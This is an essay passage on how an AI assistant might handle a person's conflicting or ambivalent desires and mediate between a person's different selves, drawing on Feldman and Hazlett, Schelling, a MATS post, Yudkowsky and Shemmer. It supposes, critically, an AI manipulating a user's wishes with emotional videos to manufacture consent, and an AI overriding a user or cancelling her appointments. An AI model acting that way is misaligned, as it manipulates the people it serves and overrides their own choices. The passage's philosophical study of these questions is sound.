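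This view puts the decision in the right place, but it can't guarantee that a decision will be reached. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. If so, Nora might still want two incompatible lives even after perfect reflection, and the AI would be wrong to keep questioning her until she gave one up.

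The AI could then ask her what it should do while she remains torn. She might choose a weighted Nash solution, a few years for each ideal, or no help at all. Arbital describes a similar approach to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could explain that these preferences are circular and see what the person then asks for. If the answer varied with the wording of the explanation, the helper could let the person pick from all three toppings at once, or just make sure that the pizza wasn't poisoned. An AI could protect Nora from losing her studio or missing her son's operation without knowing how she ought to divide an ordinary week.

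### An AI as mediator

Nora can negotiate with herself because she holds both her ideals at once, but Schelling's smoker can't, because his two selves are never present at the same time. An AI could do much of the work that Schelling would have given to the two selves' attorneys. It could talk to the smoker in the morning and again at night, remember what each self said, and carry offers between them. It would also be more independent than the forum author with bipolar II disorder, who drafted an agreement between three moods while in one of them.

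But the AI would first have to learn what both selves want. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post written at MATS, an AI safety research programme, under Richard Ngo's mentorship, treats preferences as sub-agents that compete for a person's attention and lie dormant most of the time. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. In the supermarket he thinks about his veganism but not his family. At Christmas his family cooks him a chicken, and both preferences become active. Whichever loses will bother him afterwards. If he eats the chicken, guilt may lead him to donate to an animal charity, and if he refuses it, he may be especially grateful and helpful for the rest of the visit.

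The post offers ideas for a model but no tests of one on people. Still, if Bob is typical, an assistant that learned from people's behaviour could easily misread them. It might take Bob's donation as a sign that he cares more about animals than it had thought, when he was making up for a meal. An assistant that set up his preferences while he was shopping would learn only what the vegan part of him wants.

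A commenter on the post describes a bias that would be harder to correct. The morning after a party, the part of a person that wants to be productive has a reason to prevent the next party, while the part that enjoys drinking thinks only about the night itself and has no reason to prevent the next morning's resolutions. The commenter infers that long-term motives tend to win when people reflect, although many people keep drinking for years, perhaps because they come to see themselves as people who like parties. An AI that waited for a thoughtful moment to ask about drinking would therefore mostly hear from the part that wants to be productive. To mediate fairly, it would also have to ask during the party and decide how much weight to give a drunk person's answer.

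An AI mediating such a bargain would also have to avoid producing the agreement it was looking for. It could end Nora's conflict by showing her touching videos of her children until she lost interest in painting, and she would then consent to a life without it. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* rules this out by excluding arguments that work by hacking the brain and by tying what is right to the person as she is now. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right for you. Likewise, what Nora wants after watching the videos isn't evidence of what she wanted before. But honest mediation also changes people, and it may be hard for an AI to distinguish a moving argument from a manipulative one.

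Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should act on a guess about what the friend would want only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful AI, because he doesn't think a genie would be helping Fred if it granted a disastrous wish after Fred had told it to stop arguing.

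Shemmer suggests a weaker condition for advice from an informed self: someone the actual person has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice makes sense. He considers an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence allows but doesn't require. The informed self may want the actual person to convert too, but that person can reasonably refuse. Shemmer argues that even this version of the theory fails to match our ordinary idea of well-being, but the condition is still sensible for an AI's advice. If an informed Nora had become a full-time painter through a similar leap of faith, the AI could tell the actual Nora about it but shouldn't cancel her appointments to make time for painting.

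The smoker needs something stricter than either rule, because one self could agree to a plan that the other hated. The AI could put the same terms to him morning and night, and act on them only if he accepted both times. He would also need a way to withdraw that he couldn't use at the first craving. A day's notice might work, since both selves would probably have been in control before it ran out. Fred should have no such veto when he is angry. He rejected his hatred when he was calm, and Steve's safety can't depend on whether Fred agrees again in anger.

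Nora could consent at any time, but she might come to rely on the AI too much. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that argued with people about their extrapolated wishes would harm them, and that they should work out their own philosophies. Otherwise, he warns, people might consult their extrapolated wishes for an answer and find that their only method of reaching one was to consult those wishes. If Nora let the AI plan every week, she might stop asking herself how much painting matters to her, and the AI would have less and less to extrapolate from.
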